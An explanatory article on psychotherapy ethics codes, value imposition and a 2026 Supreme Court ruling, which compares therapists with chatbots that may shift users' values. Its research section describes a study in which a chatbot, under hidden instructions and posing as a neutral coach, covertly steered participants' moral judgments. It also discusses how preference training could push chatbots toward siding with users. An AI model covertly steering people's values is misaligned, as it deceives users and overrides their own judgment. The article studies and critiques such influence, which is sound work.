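# Psychotherapy ethics and AI influence on what people want

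## How therapy changes what people want, and the rules it works under

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological problems through planned conversation with a trained professional. People usually come to feel better or to cope with something, and some also leave wanting different things. Therapists work under written ethical rules, several of which limit how they may bring about such a change. People now also talk to chatbots about their private lives, and those conversations can change what they want too. The professions wrote most of their rules before such programs existed.

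In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old woman has spent most of her life trying to please a harsh father. She rings him every evening, she became an accountant because he respects accountants, and she feels sick for days after he criticises her. She asks a therapist to help her stop disappointing him. Fourteen months later she no longer wants his approval. She visits once a month, his remarks annoy her for an hour or so, and she is retraining as a nurse. She thinks the therapy worked, but her father thinks the therapist turned her against him.

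The same change could happen without a therapist. The woman could type to a chatbot most nights for fourteen months, at first for help wording messages to her father and later about the father himself. Anyone who accepts one of these changes and objects to the other has to point to a difference in how they came about: whether she knew she might come to want different things, whether the reasons that moved her were her own, whether somebody else gained, and whether she could have disagreed and stopped. It is hard to evaluate the changes only by whether she is better off, because she now judges that by the wants the conversations left her with, and at the start she would have called the same outcome a failure.

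### Desires and values

A desire is a state of wanting a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it through its usual effects on how a person acts, feels and thinks. For example, if Nora desires tea, she will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't have one right away, she will still feel the urge. Desires can be weak or strong, and Burdman argues in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* that strength has several dimensions, none of them privileged, including how long a desire persists and how often it returns. The woman's wish for praise might still return every week but now pass within the hour, in which case it has weakened in duration but not in frequency.

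Desires also conflict. In *Thinking about Conflicts of Desire*, Richardson (2009) gives the general form, in which a person desires two things and recognises that they cannot both come true. For example, she wants her father's approval and wants to leave accountancy, but knows that he would never approve of her leaving.

A value is a general and lasting view of what matters, which ranks desires and guides choices across situations. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory underlies much of the survey research on values, values differ from norms and attitudes because they apply beyond any specific action or situation. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the examples of obedience and honesty, either of which may matter to a person at work, in sport, with family or with strangers. Thinking that people should honour their parents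 is therefore a value, while wanting one's father to praise a promotion is a desire.

A person's value priorities are the relative weights they give to different values at a given moment, as measured by a questionnaire. Researchers usually calculate them by subtracting the person's average rating from their rating of each value. Suppose the woman rates obedience 5 and independence 3, and her average over all values is 4. Her priorities are then +1 for obedience and −1 for independence. If a year later she rates independence 6 and her average has risen to 5, her priority for independence rises to +1, while her priority for obedience falls to 0 even though she still rates it 5.

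A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The standard example is a drinker who wants a drink and also wants to stop wanting it.

These terms distinguish several changes in the woman that would all look to an observer like fewer phone calls. She may have lost one desire and kept all her values, so that family matters to her as much as ever but she no longer needs this man's praise. Or her value priorities may have shifted, so that she now puts independence above obedience with everyone, including her employer. Or she may have wished for years that she could stop caring what the man thought, and the conversations satisfied that second-order desire.

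### Three therapies and how each alters a want

Cognitive therapy, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, works on the beliefs behind a want. The therapist asks the woman what goes through her mind when her father is displeased, and she finds something like "if he is disappointed in me, I am worthless". She writes down how strongly she believes it, then the evidence for and against. To test the belief, she predicts what will happen if she skips one evening's call (he will stop speaking to her, she will be unable to work), then skips it and compares the prediction with what happened. If she gives up the belief, she no longer has that reason for the want. This works only on wants that depend on such beliefs, so if she wants her father's love for its own sake, an experiment can't show her that she is mistaken.

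In psychodynamic therapy, which descends from Freud's psychoanalysis, the therapist looks for where a want came from. The therapist listens for patterns and offers interpretations, for example that the client was safe as a child when her father was pleased and frightened when he was not, and that she still acts as though this were so. Part of the evidence comes from her behaviour in sessions. She apologises for arriving two minutes late and watches the therapist's face for annoyance, and the therapist points out that she is responding as she did to her father (this is called transference). Once she sees the want as a response to a danger that has passed, it may weaken. But every want has an origin, including the ones she is glad to have, so learning the origin does not show that she should give the want up. She also has few ways to check whether the therapist has found the right origin.

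Acceptance and commitment therapy helps the client decide what she wants to live by, without trying to remove her craving for approval. In a typical exercise, she imagines her eightieth birthday and writes down what she would like people to say about her. The therapist then helps her separate the answers she cares about from those she gives because she thinks she should. She rates how well her recent weeks fit those values and commits to small steps that fit them better. She also practises noticing "I have let him down" as a thought that comes and goes, without arguing with it or obeying it. The craving may never disappear, but the aim is for it to no longer determine what she does. According to the American Psychological Association's *Struggling with your career?* (2026), an intervention based on this therapy was associated with better well-being and less distress among people facing difficulties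 at work. These measures of how people feel don't show whether their values changed.

All three methods ask the client to do the judging, but they still leave the therapist considerable discretion. The therapist picks which belief to test first, which childhood memory to dwell on, and which of the client's birthday answers sounds like duty. A therapist who privately thinks that grown women should not ring their fathers every night can act on that opinion in each of these choices without stating it. A chatbot can use the same techniques, since they consist of questions and suggestions in ordinary language.

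### What an ethics code is and who enforces it

A professional ethics code is a set of rules that a profession's association writes for its members. Committees of practitioners draft it, and the association's governing body adopts it. Family therapists, for example, work under the *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT). The association's board issued the code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and its ethics committee enforces it.

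The two main US codes for psychotherapy are those of the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Counseling Association (ACA). Both mix ideals with enforceable rules. The APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) has five general principles that psychologists should aspire to, including respect for self-determination, but psychologists can't be punished for falling short of them. Its ten sections of standards set out what psychologists must and must not do. Many of these standards use the word "reasonable", which the code defines by the prevailing judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. Chatbots have no equivalent group of colleagues whose judgment could set that standard.

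A complaint about a therapist can go to a professional association or a state licensing board. The American Psychological Association (APA) can sanction its members and, at worst, expel them. The ethics committee behind the American Counseling Association's *Ethical & Professional Standards* handles complaints against that association's active members. Expulsion does not stop anyone from practising, but a licensing board can suspend or revoke a therapist's licence. Many boards build an association's code into their own rules. The APA's draft revision, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), explains that such boards can punish psychologists who never joined the APA, and that the APA has no control over how boards interpret the code.

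The client can also sue for malpractice, but must prove that the therapist fell below the profession's standard of care and that this caused harm. Under both codes, a breach does not by itself establish legal liability, but a lawyer may cite the code as evidence of what competent therapists do.

These routes usually start with a complaint, most often from the client, so they are especially weak at catching changes in what a client wants. A client who has come to want what the therapist wanted for her is content and has no reason to complain.

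### Where the two codes stand

The Council of Representatives of the American Psychological Association (APA) adopted the current ethics code in August 2002 and amended it in 2010 and 2016. The present version took effect on 1 January 2017. A full replacement has been in development for years; the last comprehensive rewrite was in 2002, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. The task force published its draft in December 2024 and received more than 2,650 comments by the March 2025 deadline. The International Association of Applied Psychology (IAAP, 2025) expected another comment period, and the task force was still discussing a "current draft" at the APA convention in August 2026. The 2017 version governs until the council adopts a new code. Even then, the APA will judge any complaint by the version in force when the conduct took place.

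The draft has eight principles instead of five. Under one, psychologists guard against personal, financial and other factors that could lead to undue influence, and avoid coercion that diminishes people's voluntary decisions. Under another, psychologists who help develop new technologies, including conversational AI, are to make reasonable efforts to ensure that what they help create follows the code's core principles. Both are unenforceable ideals. The draft also adds a section of enforceable standards on technology, but these too apply only to psychologists, so the code would not cover a company that builds a chatbot without any psychologists.

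Counsellors still work under the American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* (2014). Unlike the APA's 2017 code, it has a standard whose title explicitly opposes imposing one's own values on clients. According to the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC, 2026), a committee reviewed the code in 2023 and 2024, and a task force began redrafting it in January 2025, aiming for a shorter code with separate guidelines for fast-moving subjects such as artificial intelligence. The draft went out for comment in spring 2026. One counsellors' association, PCA, complained in *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026) that only 80 people had engaged with it by the time of the ACA's conference.

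The American Counseling Association (ACA) took down the draft of its code after comments closed on 24 April. It promised the final version for the fall in a notice on its code of ethics site (*ACA Code of Ethics*, 2026), but that version had not appeared by late November. The ACA's newest item at that point was a 2 November video about advocacy and the midterm elections (American Counseling Association, 2026).

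The delay probably makes little difference to the woman and her father. The draft of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* keeps the 2014 standard on personal values word for word, and informed consent remains an ongoing part of the work. The draft is a little stricter elsewhere. Counsellors would have to tell clients when they use AI for their records, and they would change roles with a client (for example, from individual to family counselling) only in exceptional circumstances.

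### Chatbots and preference training

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on a large language model, a huge collection of numbers that a developer has adjusted using an enormous amount of text until the program predicts well what comes next. To write an answer, the program predicts a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. A model that has had only this first stage of training will continue any text in any manner, helpful or not.

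Preference training makes it into something people want to talk to. The developer has the model write two answers to the same message, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, picks the better one. From a large number of such choices the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts the judges' choice: in the usual formula, the chance that they prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's model in small steps so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the judges' choices.)

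The judge typically sees one answer or one conversation, not how the user fares over the following year. Suppose the woman writes that her father has humiliated her again. One candidate reply calls him toxic, and another asks what she would like from him. If judges slightly prefer replies that take the user's side, training makes such replies more likely for every user with a difficult parent. Over fourteen months of evening conversations, this could greatly change what she wants from her father, even if nobody at the company had any view about fathers. A therapist who pushed her equally hard would have some reason for it, and a supervisor could ask what it was.

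The model itself does not normally change while she talks to it. But it receives the conversation so far and, in products with a memory feature, notes from earlier conversations, so its replies can still become more personal over the months.

The professional rules that bear on the therapist's case require her to obtain informed consent, respect the client's autonomy, limit any steering of an undecided client, and keep to the boundaries of her role. They also forbid her to impose values or use undue influence or manipulation.

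## What has been measured: value change in therapy clients and chatbot users

Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether clients take on their therapists' values. Clients who improve often end up with values closer to their therapist's, but these studies can't show that the therapist caused the change. Experiments with chatbots give better evidence of cause because the researchers decide who has which conversation. However, these conversations usually last minutes, while therapy lasts months.

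### Clients who come to resemble their therapists

The psychologist David Rosenthal published the first of these studies in 1955. He tested 12 patients' moral values about sex, aggression and authority before and after therapy, and compared them with their therapists' values. The patients who improved tended to have moved closer to their therapist's values.

*Effects of Counselor Religious Values on the Client's Perception of the Counselor* (Wicker, 1987) describes several later studies with similar results. Farson (1961) found the same trend among client-centred therapists, who try to let the client direct the work, and it was stronger among the less competent ones. Welkowitz, Ortmeyer and Cohn (1967) found that the patients rated most improved were also more similar to their therapists. Beutler, Pollack and Jobe (1978) found that clients who had adopted more of their therapist's values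 rated their own improvement higher.

Other results are less clear. Nawas and Landfield (1963) saw the opposite trend, with the most improved patients relying more on their own ways of describing people and the less improved ones adopting the therapist's, but it was not statistically significant. Hogan and colleagues (2016), cited in Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023), found no significant link between the outcome of therapy and how far the client's values differed from the therapist's. According to the review *Values in Psychotherapy* (1996), good outcomes go with client and therapist values that are similar but not identical. Such similarity may exist before the first session, so it is weaker evidence of influence than the movement that Rosenthal measured.

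A client's values can move toward the therapist's for reasons other than the therapist's influence. Suppose that therapists rate independence at 5 on average, the general population rates it at 4.5, and people who start therapy while depressed rate it at 3. A client who recovers and returns to 4.5 has cut her distance from her therapist from 2 points to half a point, even if the therapist had no influence on her values. Welkowitz and colleagues found that therapists resembled their own patients more than patients paired with them at random, which a general recovery would not explain. But clients often choose their therapist, and those who dislike a therapist's outlook may leave, which could also produce this resemblance. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign clients to therapists at random and also measure people who are still waiting for treatment.

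It is also hard to show that convergence helped the client. If the therapist rates the improvement, the therapist's values affect the rating. A therapist who thinks that healthy adults are independent of their parents will probably count the accountant in the earlier example as improved once she stops ringing her father every night. The client's own rating has the same problem if she has adopted the therapist's values.

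Bascuñán and colleagues describe a Chilean survey in which 65 per cent of 141 therapists and 68 per cent of 120 clients thought that the therapist's personal values affect the therapy. Yet 87 per cent of the therapists said that a conflict between their values and a client's had rarely or never troubled them. If therapists seldom notice such conflicts, they are unlikely to discuss them with a supervisor.

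### Experiments that set out to change values

Psychologists have also tried to change people's values on purpose. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles. Most participants were students, and 14 of the experiments aimed only to strengthen self-transcendence, the group of values that concern other people's welfare. The experimenters mostly succeeded, and the changes lasted at least until the final measurement.

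The usual measure of success is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much people typically differ from the average). With a d of 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69 per cent of the lower group.

Arieli and colleagues gave participants a 30-minute programme in which they read evidence that helping others is good for people and more common than they might think, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one such occasion, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. They then gave more importance to self-transcendence (d = 0.53), and much of the increase remained after four weeks (d = 0.43).

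Subtler methods also changed people's values. Maio and colleagues showed people a made-up ranking of their peers' values and asked them to write about why their peers valued the top one so highly. That value became more important to them, and opposing values became less important. Maio and Olson found that participants rated self-transcendence values as more important after listing reasons why those values were or were not important to them. They tested the explanation that people absorb widely shared values without needing arguments for them, so their views can shift when they first look for reasons. Therapists and chatbots often ask people for such reasons.

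These experiments have weaknesses. Seven did not measure values before the intervention, and only two measured them weeks or months afterwards. Participants who have just written an essay in favour of kindness can also guess which answers the experimenter hopes for on the next questionnaire. The review excluded unpublished work, so it may have missed attempts that failed.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

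Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could shift people's moral judgments without telling them that this was its purpose. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and described eight moderately objectionable acts to them. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. Participants rated each act from 1 to 9 for how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the conversation was about the act. For the other four, the controls, it was about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight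 acts once more.

In the conversations about the acts, the chatbot had instructions that the participants did not know about. It was to make the judgment more lenient if the first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. At exactly 5, the direction was random. The instructions described the chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and told it never to state the direction. It was to use questions and comparisons, bringing up the person's motives and the pressure of the situation to encourage leniency, or foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role to encourage strictness. A therapist could ask any of these questions in good faith, so the steering might be hard to recognise from a single conversation.

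The judgments moved as intended. Among the 26 participants whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions and who came back for the follow-up, the average for acts they had first judged mildly rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation, and was 4.67 two weeks later. For acts they had judged severely, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then to 6.97. In the control condition it stayed near 5.4 throughout. The chatbot had much less effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved, and two weeks later the overall difference from the control condition in these ratings was no longer significant. (Its instructions only mentioned immorality.)

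The abstract gives very large effect sizes for these changes, from 0.735 to 1.576 immediately and up to 2.069 at the follow-up (2.269 in the results section). These effect sizes measure change within each condition. When Teng and colleagues compared the persuasive chatbot directly with the control chatbot, they reported effect sizes of only 0.181 immediately and 0.413 after two weeks.

None of these figures fits well with the rest of the published statistics. With 26 participants, an effect size of 1.576 for the change toward strictness would give a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) far smaller than the reported 0.001. Teng and colleagues may have printed the standard deviations of the participants' changes in place of the effect sizes, which would make the averages and p-values consistent. Dividing the average changes by these standard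 deviations gives effect sizes of about 0.8 for strictness and 0.5 for leniency right after the conversation, and about 0.65 and 0.5 two weeks later. For the direct comparison with the control, the reported test statistics imply effect sizes of about 0.5 immediately and 0.3 at the follow-up. These are respectable effects for five minutes of conversation, but they don't support the abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks.

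### Drift toward the middle

Regression to the mean is a further problem with the design. A person's rating depends partly on their settled opinion and partly on chance, such as their mood or how they read the sentence. If someone rates an act 8, chance has probably pushed the rating up a bit, so their next rating will tend to be lower. A rating of 2 will tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot had instructions to push high ratings down and low ratings up, so this drift toward the middle would look like successful persuasion.

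Comparing the main result with the control condition does not remove this problem, because Teng and colleagues calculated the two scores differently. In the persuasive condition, they counted any change in the intended direction as positive and divided it by the first rating. A drift from 3 to 4 therefore scores +0.33, and a drift from 8 to 7 scores +0.125. In the control condition, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so the same two drifts score +0.33 and −0.125 and partly cancel out. A chatbot with no influence could therefore score higher than the control.

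To address the concern about drift, Teng and colleagues separately analyzed the control ratings that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes of small talk, while ratings did change after persuasive conversations, so drift is unlikely to explain the immediate effect. But this doesn't show that the steering caused the change. Discussing the act for five minutes gives people a reason to reconsider it even if the chatbot doesn't push them either way, whereas people who talked about their pets can simply repeat their earlier number.

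The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the following two weeks, the high control ratings also fell (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues themselves attribute to regression to the mean. They argue that persuasion lasted because the ratings the chatbot had lowered did not change over the same period. However, those ratings might have fallen by then without any persuasion. The analysis does not compare the total change from first rating to last for persuaded and control ratings that started equally high, which is the comparison needed to test for a lasting effect. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every act would have avoided this problem.

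Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated both chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a participant could notice that the chatbot kept excusing the manager and still enjoy the conversation. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot talking about cats and dogs. And with 53 people, the absence of a significant difference doesn't establish that the ratings were equal. Teng and colleagues could simply have asked participants at the end whether they thought the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and in which direction.

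### Chatbots told not to recommend anything

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied a more common situation, in which a person thinks through a problem with a chatbot that has no secret instruction to change their morals and leaves the decision to them. In the study, 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, each of which set personal interests against obligations or ties to other people. In one, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In another, a person had to choose between a better job in a different city and staying where they and their partner liked living.

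Participants handled the first dilemma alone. Before advising on the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) for up to ten minutes. Each model had instructions to act as a thinking partner without arguing for any values or recommending an action. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Everyone then handled the third dilemma alone. After each dilemma, participants filled in a different third of a standard values questionnaire, which used a scale from 1 to 6.

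Rahman and colleagues measured what they call personal focus by averaging seven items about independence, pleasure, success and power, then subtracting the average of ten items about security, tradition and the welfare of others. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37). After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

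Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the values of personal success and status, which the conversations led participants to give more weight. Their raw ratings of concern for others barely changed. The relative weight of that concern fell mainly because their average rating across the whole questionnaire rose, just as the accountant's priority for obedience could fall while she still rated it 5.

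It is unclear why all three models moved people in this direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models carry the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which earlier tests had found in chatbot output, but they did not measure the values in these conversations. They also acknowledge that the conversations took longer than reading the text (the median difference was 3.7 minutes), so the extra time and effort could account for some or all of the shift. A control group that spent the same time making notes on the dilemma would help to settle this. A small intervention may be enough to produce such a shift. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten pictures of Western culture increased the importance of personal-focused values by a similar amount (d = 0.40) among people with both a Western and a Chinese background.

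Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved. In the advice they wrote, they reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than would be expected by chance for the same model and dilemma. But Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' advice or value rankings became more alike, so a check for uniform answers would have missed the shift in priorities. The result makes it harder to call a chatbot neutral just because it gives no recommendation.

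### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

The two experiments measured different things. Even if the two-week effect is real, they don't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and that unintended influence wears off within minutes, though they might suggest it. Teng and colleagues asked participants to judge particular acts, then asked about the same acts two weeks later. A participant might simply remember having decided that the manager wasn't so bad. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities, with new questions each time and a new dilemma in between, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat. Testing whether the instruction to persuade makes the difference would require giving both kinds of chatbot the same topics and using the same measures afterwards.

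A participant's verdict can also change without a change in values, despite the title of Teng and colleagues' paper. A participant can care about fairness at work as much as before but now think that this manager had an excuse. A shift in priorities is broader because it could affect any decision the person makes while it lasts. Even a shift that lasts a few minutes can matter if the person makes the decision during the conversation, for example by sending a resignation letter the chatbot just helped write.

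Neither experiment comes close to the accountant's fourteen months of evening conversations. According to a theory from Bardi and Goodwin that Russo and colleagues discuss, a cue can automatically make a value more prominent. The theory predicts that this change normally fades but can last if the cue keeps recurring or if the person consciously reconsiders what matters to her. Someone who discusses her father with a chatbot most nights meets both conditions. The small shifts might then add up, or she might get used to the chatbot's emphasis and stop responding to it. Researchers could find out which happens by measuring the same users' values over many months, at times when they had not just been talking to the chatbot.

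## Value imposition and the client's own goals

Value imposition occurs when a therapist presses personal values on a client in place of the client's own. Two standards in the 2014 code of the American Counseling Association (ACA) address it. The first requires counsellors to be aware of their own values, attitudes, beliefs and behaviours and to avoid imposing them. It also requires them to seek training wherever they are at risk of doing so, especially if their values conflict with the client's goals or are discriminatory. The second prohibits counsellors from referring a client solely because of the counsellor's personal values.

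Without the second standard, a counsellor could obey the first by sending away everyone whose life she disapproved of. She may still refer clients whose problems she lacks the competence to treat, and some clinicians have tried to use this exception. Barnett and Teehan (2022), in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, describe lawsuits over clinicians and trainees who wanted to refer gay clients elsewhere on religious grounds. Such a clinician could argue that her disapproval makes her less competent with these clients, so referring them is respectful. But if disapproval counted as incompetence, the counsellors who disapproved most strongly would be the freest to refer. The American Counseling Association (ACA) rejected such referrals after one of the cases, and its remedy is training. Its 2026 draft adds supervision and includes respect for clients' goals in the standard on referral. Psychologists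 have more room to argue for such referrals because the code of the American Psychological Association (APA) has no matching standard.

### Imposing, disclosing, arguing and selecting

Neither standard explains what counts as imposing, and therapists can bring in their values in milder ways. With the accountant who rings her harsh father every evening, a therapist could disclose a value by saying "I couldn't bear such calls myself", or even by wearing a crucifix or a wedding ring. The therapist could argue for a value by giving her reasons against the calls, such as that she feels sick for days after her father criticises her, and taking her answer seriously. Treating her disagreement as a symptom would be imposing, and so would being warm only when she reports having skipped a call. Selecting which calls to discuss is harder to notice, as when the therapist asks every week about the ones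 that upset her and never about the ones she enjoyed.

A remark that one client takes as a disclosure can put pressure on another. This client has spent most of her life working out what people in authority want and giving it to them. If her therapist mentions disliking nightly calls, she may stop making them to please the therapist, which would leave her original problem intact.

The rule is hardest to apply to selection, because asking one question means leaving out others. *An Examination of the Role of Values in Counselling and Psychotherapy* (Dragan, 1974) cites an analysis of therapy sessions that Carl Rogers conducted and taped. Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, meant to let clients lead, but he shaped what they talked about by responding more encouragingly when they described feelings or spoke well of themselves. A therapist can check for a leaning by imagining that the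 client had the opposite wish. If the accountant had arrived wanting to cut her father off, would the therapist have asked about her happy memories of him as often as the therapist now asks about the bad calls? Some imbalance would be justified if, for instance, her father were violent, but the therapist should be able to give the reason.

Some writers think therapy consists mostly of this sort of steering. *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion* analyses the films in which Rogers, Albert Ellis and Fritz Perls each hold a session with the same client, Gloria Szymanski. It concludes that attempts to convert a client's values are integral to therapy, though there is less evidence that they succeed. Three filmed demonstrations can show how therapists steer, but they are limited evidence for a claim about therapy in general.

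Therapists can also be so afraid of imposing their values that they withhold things the client needs to hear. In an interview in *The attitudes of mental health professionals towards patients' desire for children*, a psychologist recalls a patient with schizophrenia who had been a threat to her two children, both of whom were in care. Shortly before leaving hospital, the patient asked whether she could have another baby. The psychologist feared for the child but felt that she was "not allowed" to say so, and said that of course it was possible. Sharing her concern would have been less neutral, but it would have helped the patient decide, and the decision would still have been the patient's.

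### The argument that neutrality is impossible

In the 1950s, according to Dragan, many counsellors tried to keep their values out of their work altogether. By the end of that decade, more and more of them were writing that it couldn't be done. The argument has two premises:

1. Therapy needs goals. Without one, neither person can tell whether the therapy is working or what to do next.
2. A goal presupposes some view of a good life. To call a change an improvement, someone must think that the client's life is better with it.

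It follows that every therapy carries values.

Even a client-centred therapist, who might reject the first premise and say that the client supplies the direction, counts it as progress when clients start to decide for themselves, and not everyone shares that goal. In *Cultural suitability of schema therapy*, a clinician who prized independence said that she struggled most with clients whose cultures obliged them to look after their families, and that she had to stop herself from trying to save these clients. *Ethical dilemmas in the development of college psychological counseling* adds that clients who expect guidance from an authority may leave a counsellor who refuses to give it.

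The second premise is true of every goal, but for some goals it is nearly trivial. A client who wants her panic attacks to stop assumes only that life is better without them, and her therapist surely agrees. The therapy rests on a value, but the therapist hasn't imposed it. The argument therefore shows that therapists can't keep values out of therapy, which is much weaker than showing that they can't avoid imposing their own on clients. In one of Dragan's examples, a very able client wants to drive a semi-trailer truck, and his counsellor says that all work has dignity but privately ranks the professions higher. Helping him get his licence and steering him toward law school would both rest on values, but only steering him toward law school would replace his values with the counsellor's.

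Dragan goes further and argues that even a counsellor who tries hard to be value-free puts pressure on the client, because clients guess what the unspoken beliefs are and may adopt them. This is plausible, particularly for someone like the accountant, but Dragan supports it with the opinions of earlier therapists and with studies of convergence such as Rosenthal's, which can't show what caused the clients to change.

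### Three fallback positions

If therapists can't be neutral, they need another way to avoid imposing their values. They could disclose those values so that clients can allow for them. Barnett and Teehan recommend raising possible conflicts early and stating any religious basis of the therapy on a website and again when clients give consent. Disclosure works well for values that a therapist knows about and can state in a sentence, but badly for those that show up only in the choice of questions. A client who admires her therapist may also treat the disclosure as advice.

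Another position is that therapists may promote values tied to health, such as coping with stress or being honest with oneself, but should keep out of the client's morals, religion and politics. But it is hard to decide which values belong to health. Fulford, in *Neuroscience and Values*, doubts that psychiatrists can remove contested values even from diagnosis, and warns that a consensus on values easily becomes an enforced one. After the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, a therapist who promoted only "health" could still have pressed gay clients to become straight.

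In *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, Alan Tjeltveit (1999) argues that therapists need ethical theory, and not only a code and a notion of health, to think about value conversion, in which clients come to hold their therapist's values. His reason is that therapists influence their clients' ethical convictions in their ordinary work. According to a review in Metapsychology, he is especially good on what the ends of therapy should be, the varieties of implicit influence, and the possibilities and dangers of working openly with a client's moral views. On an approach like this, a conversion is acceptable only if both its end and its means can be defended. If the accountant comes to value independence as her therapist does, it matters whether that is a proper aim for therapy that began with a request to stop disappointing her father, and whether she got there through open discussion or by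 noticing which stories made the therapist lean forward.

But ethical theories conflict. A utilitarian might approve of the conversion because the client is happier, while a Kantian might object that the therapist bypassed her reasoning. A therapist who is free to choose the theory can probably find one that justifies what they already wanted to do.

The simplest remaining position, and perhaps the most natural reading of the ACA's rule, is that the therapist should find out what the client wants and help her get it. One objection is that people can want bad things. *Virtues as protective factors for adolescent mental health* points out that some values harm the person who holds them or the people around her, but also that letting a group decide which values are acceptable is dangerous, since groups have often approved of terrible ones. A second objection is that the client may want something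 only because other people have made her afraid not to want it. Attempts to change sexual orientation raise both problems.

### A counsellor who says she follows her clients' goals

In 2019, Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors. The law covers any practice or treatment that tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behaviour or to reduce attraction to people of the same sex. It explicitly allows counsellors to offer acceptance and support while a young person explores an identity, and to help someone undergoing gender transition. A counsellor who breaks the law risks a fine, probation or the loss of her licence.

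Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, sued before the state had taken any action against her. Her account of her work, as set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), is almost a paraphrase of the ACA's standard. She says that she starts without predetermined goals, does not seek to impose her values, and chooses her methods only after clients have told her what they want. Some clients are content with their orientation and want help with family or social problems, and she doesn't try to change their orientation. Others want to reduce or eliminate unwanted attractions, and she wants to help them too. She uses only conversation, not medication or physical techniques. Two lower courts refused to block the law while the case went on. They treated it as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so the state only had to show that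 it was rationally related to a legitimate interest.

On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that all Chiles does is speak, and that a state can't turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment. He compared her with a man whom California prosecuted for disturbing the peace because of the words on his jacket. That law was generally about conduct, but in his case the state was punishing a message. Colorado's law also favors one viewpoint, since Chiles may help a gay client accept his orientation but may not help him try to change it. The First Amendment almost never lets a government permit one viewpoint and ban its opposite.

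Colorado replied that states have always policed substandard care, but Gorsuch rejected each of its three examples as a precedent. Licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976. Informed consent laws regulate what doctors say in connection with physical procedures that would be assault without consent. In a malpractice suit, the patient has to prove an injury, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor without showing that she had hurt anyone.

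Gorsuch's most relevant argument is that professional opinion changes. If states could ban whatever the profession currently considers substandard, a state in the 1950s could have banned counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. The same objection applies to the "health values" position, though he uses it to limit governments, not to tell therapists how to behave.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the law discriminated by viewpoint. She added that an opposite law that barred counsellors from affirming a minor's orientation would be unconstitutional for the same reason. But she thought a law about the content of therapy that favoured neither side would raise a harder question, and might deserve less suspicion because so much medical care consists of talking.

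Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that Colorado was regulating a treatment that happened to consist of words. Standards of care always favor some advice over other advice. A state can forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less without having to forbid the opposite advice too. Patients come to a professional because they can't evaluate the whole medical debate themselves, so they gain little from hearing every viewpoint in it. She feared that counsellors could now use the First Amendment to challenge many other rules, including a Colorado rule against exercising undue influence on a client.

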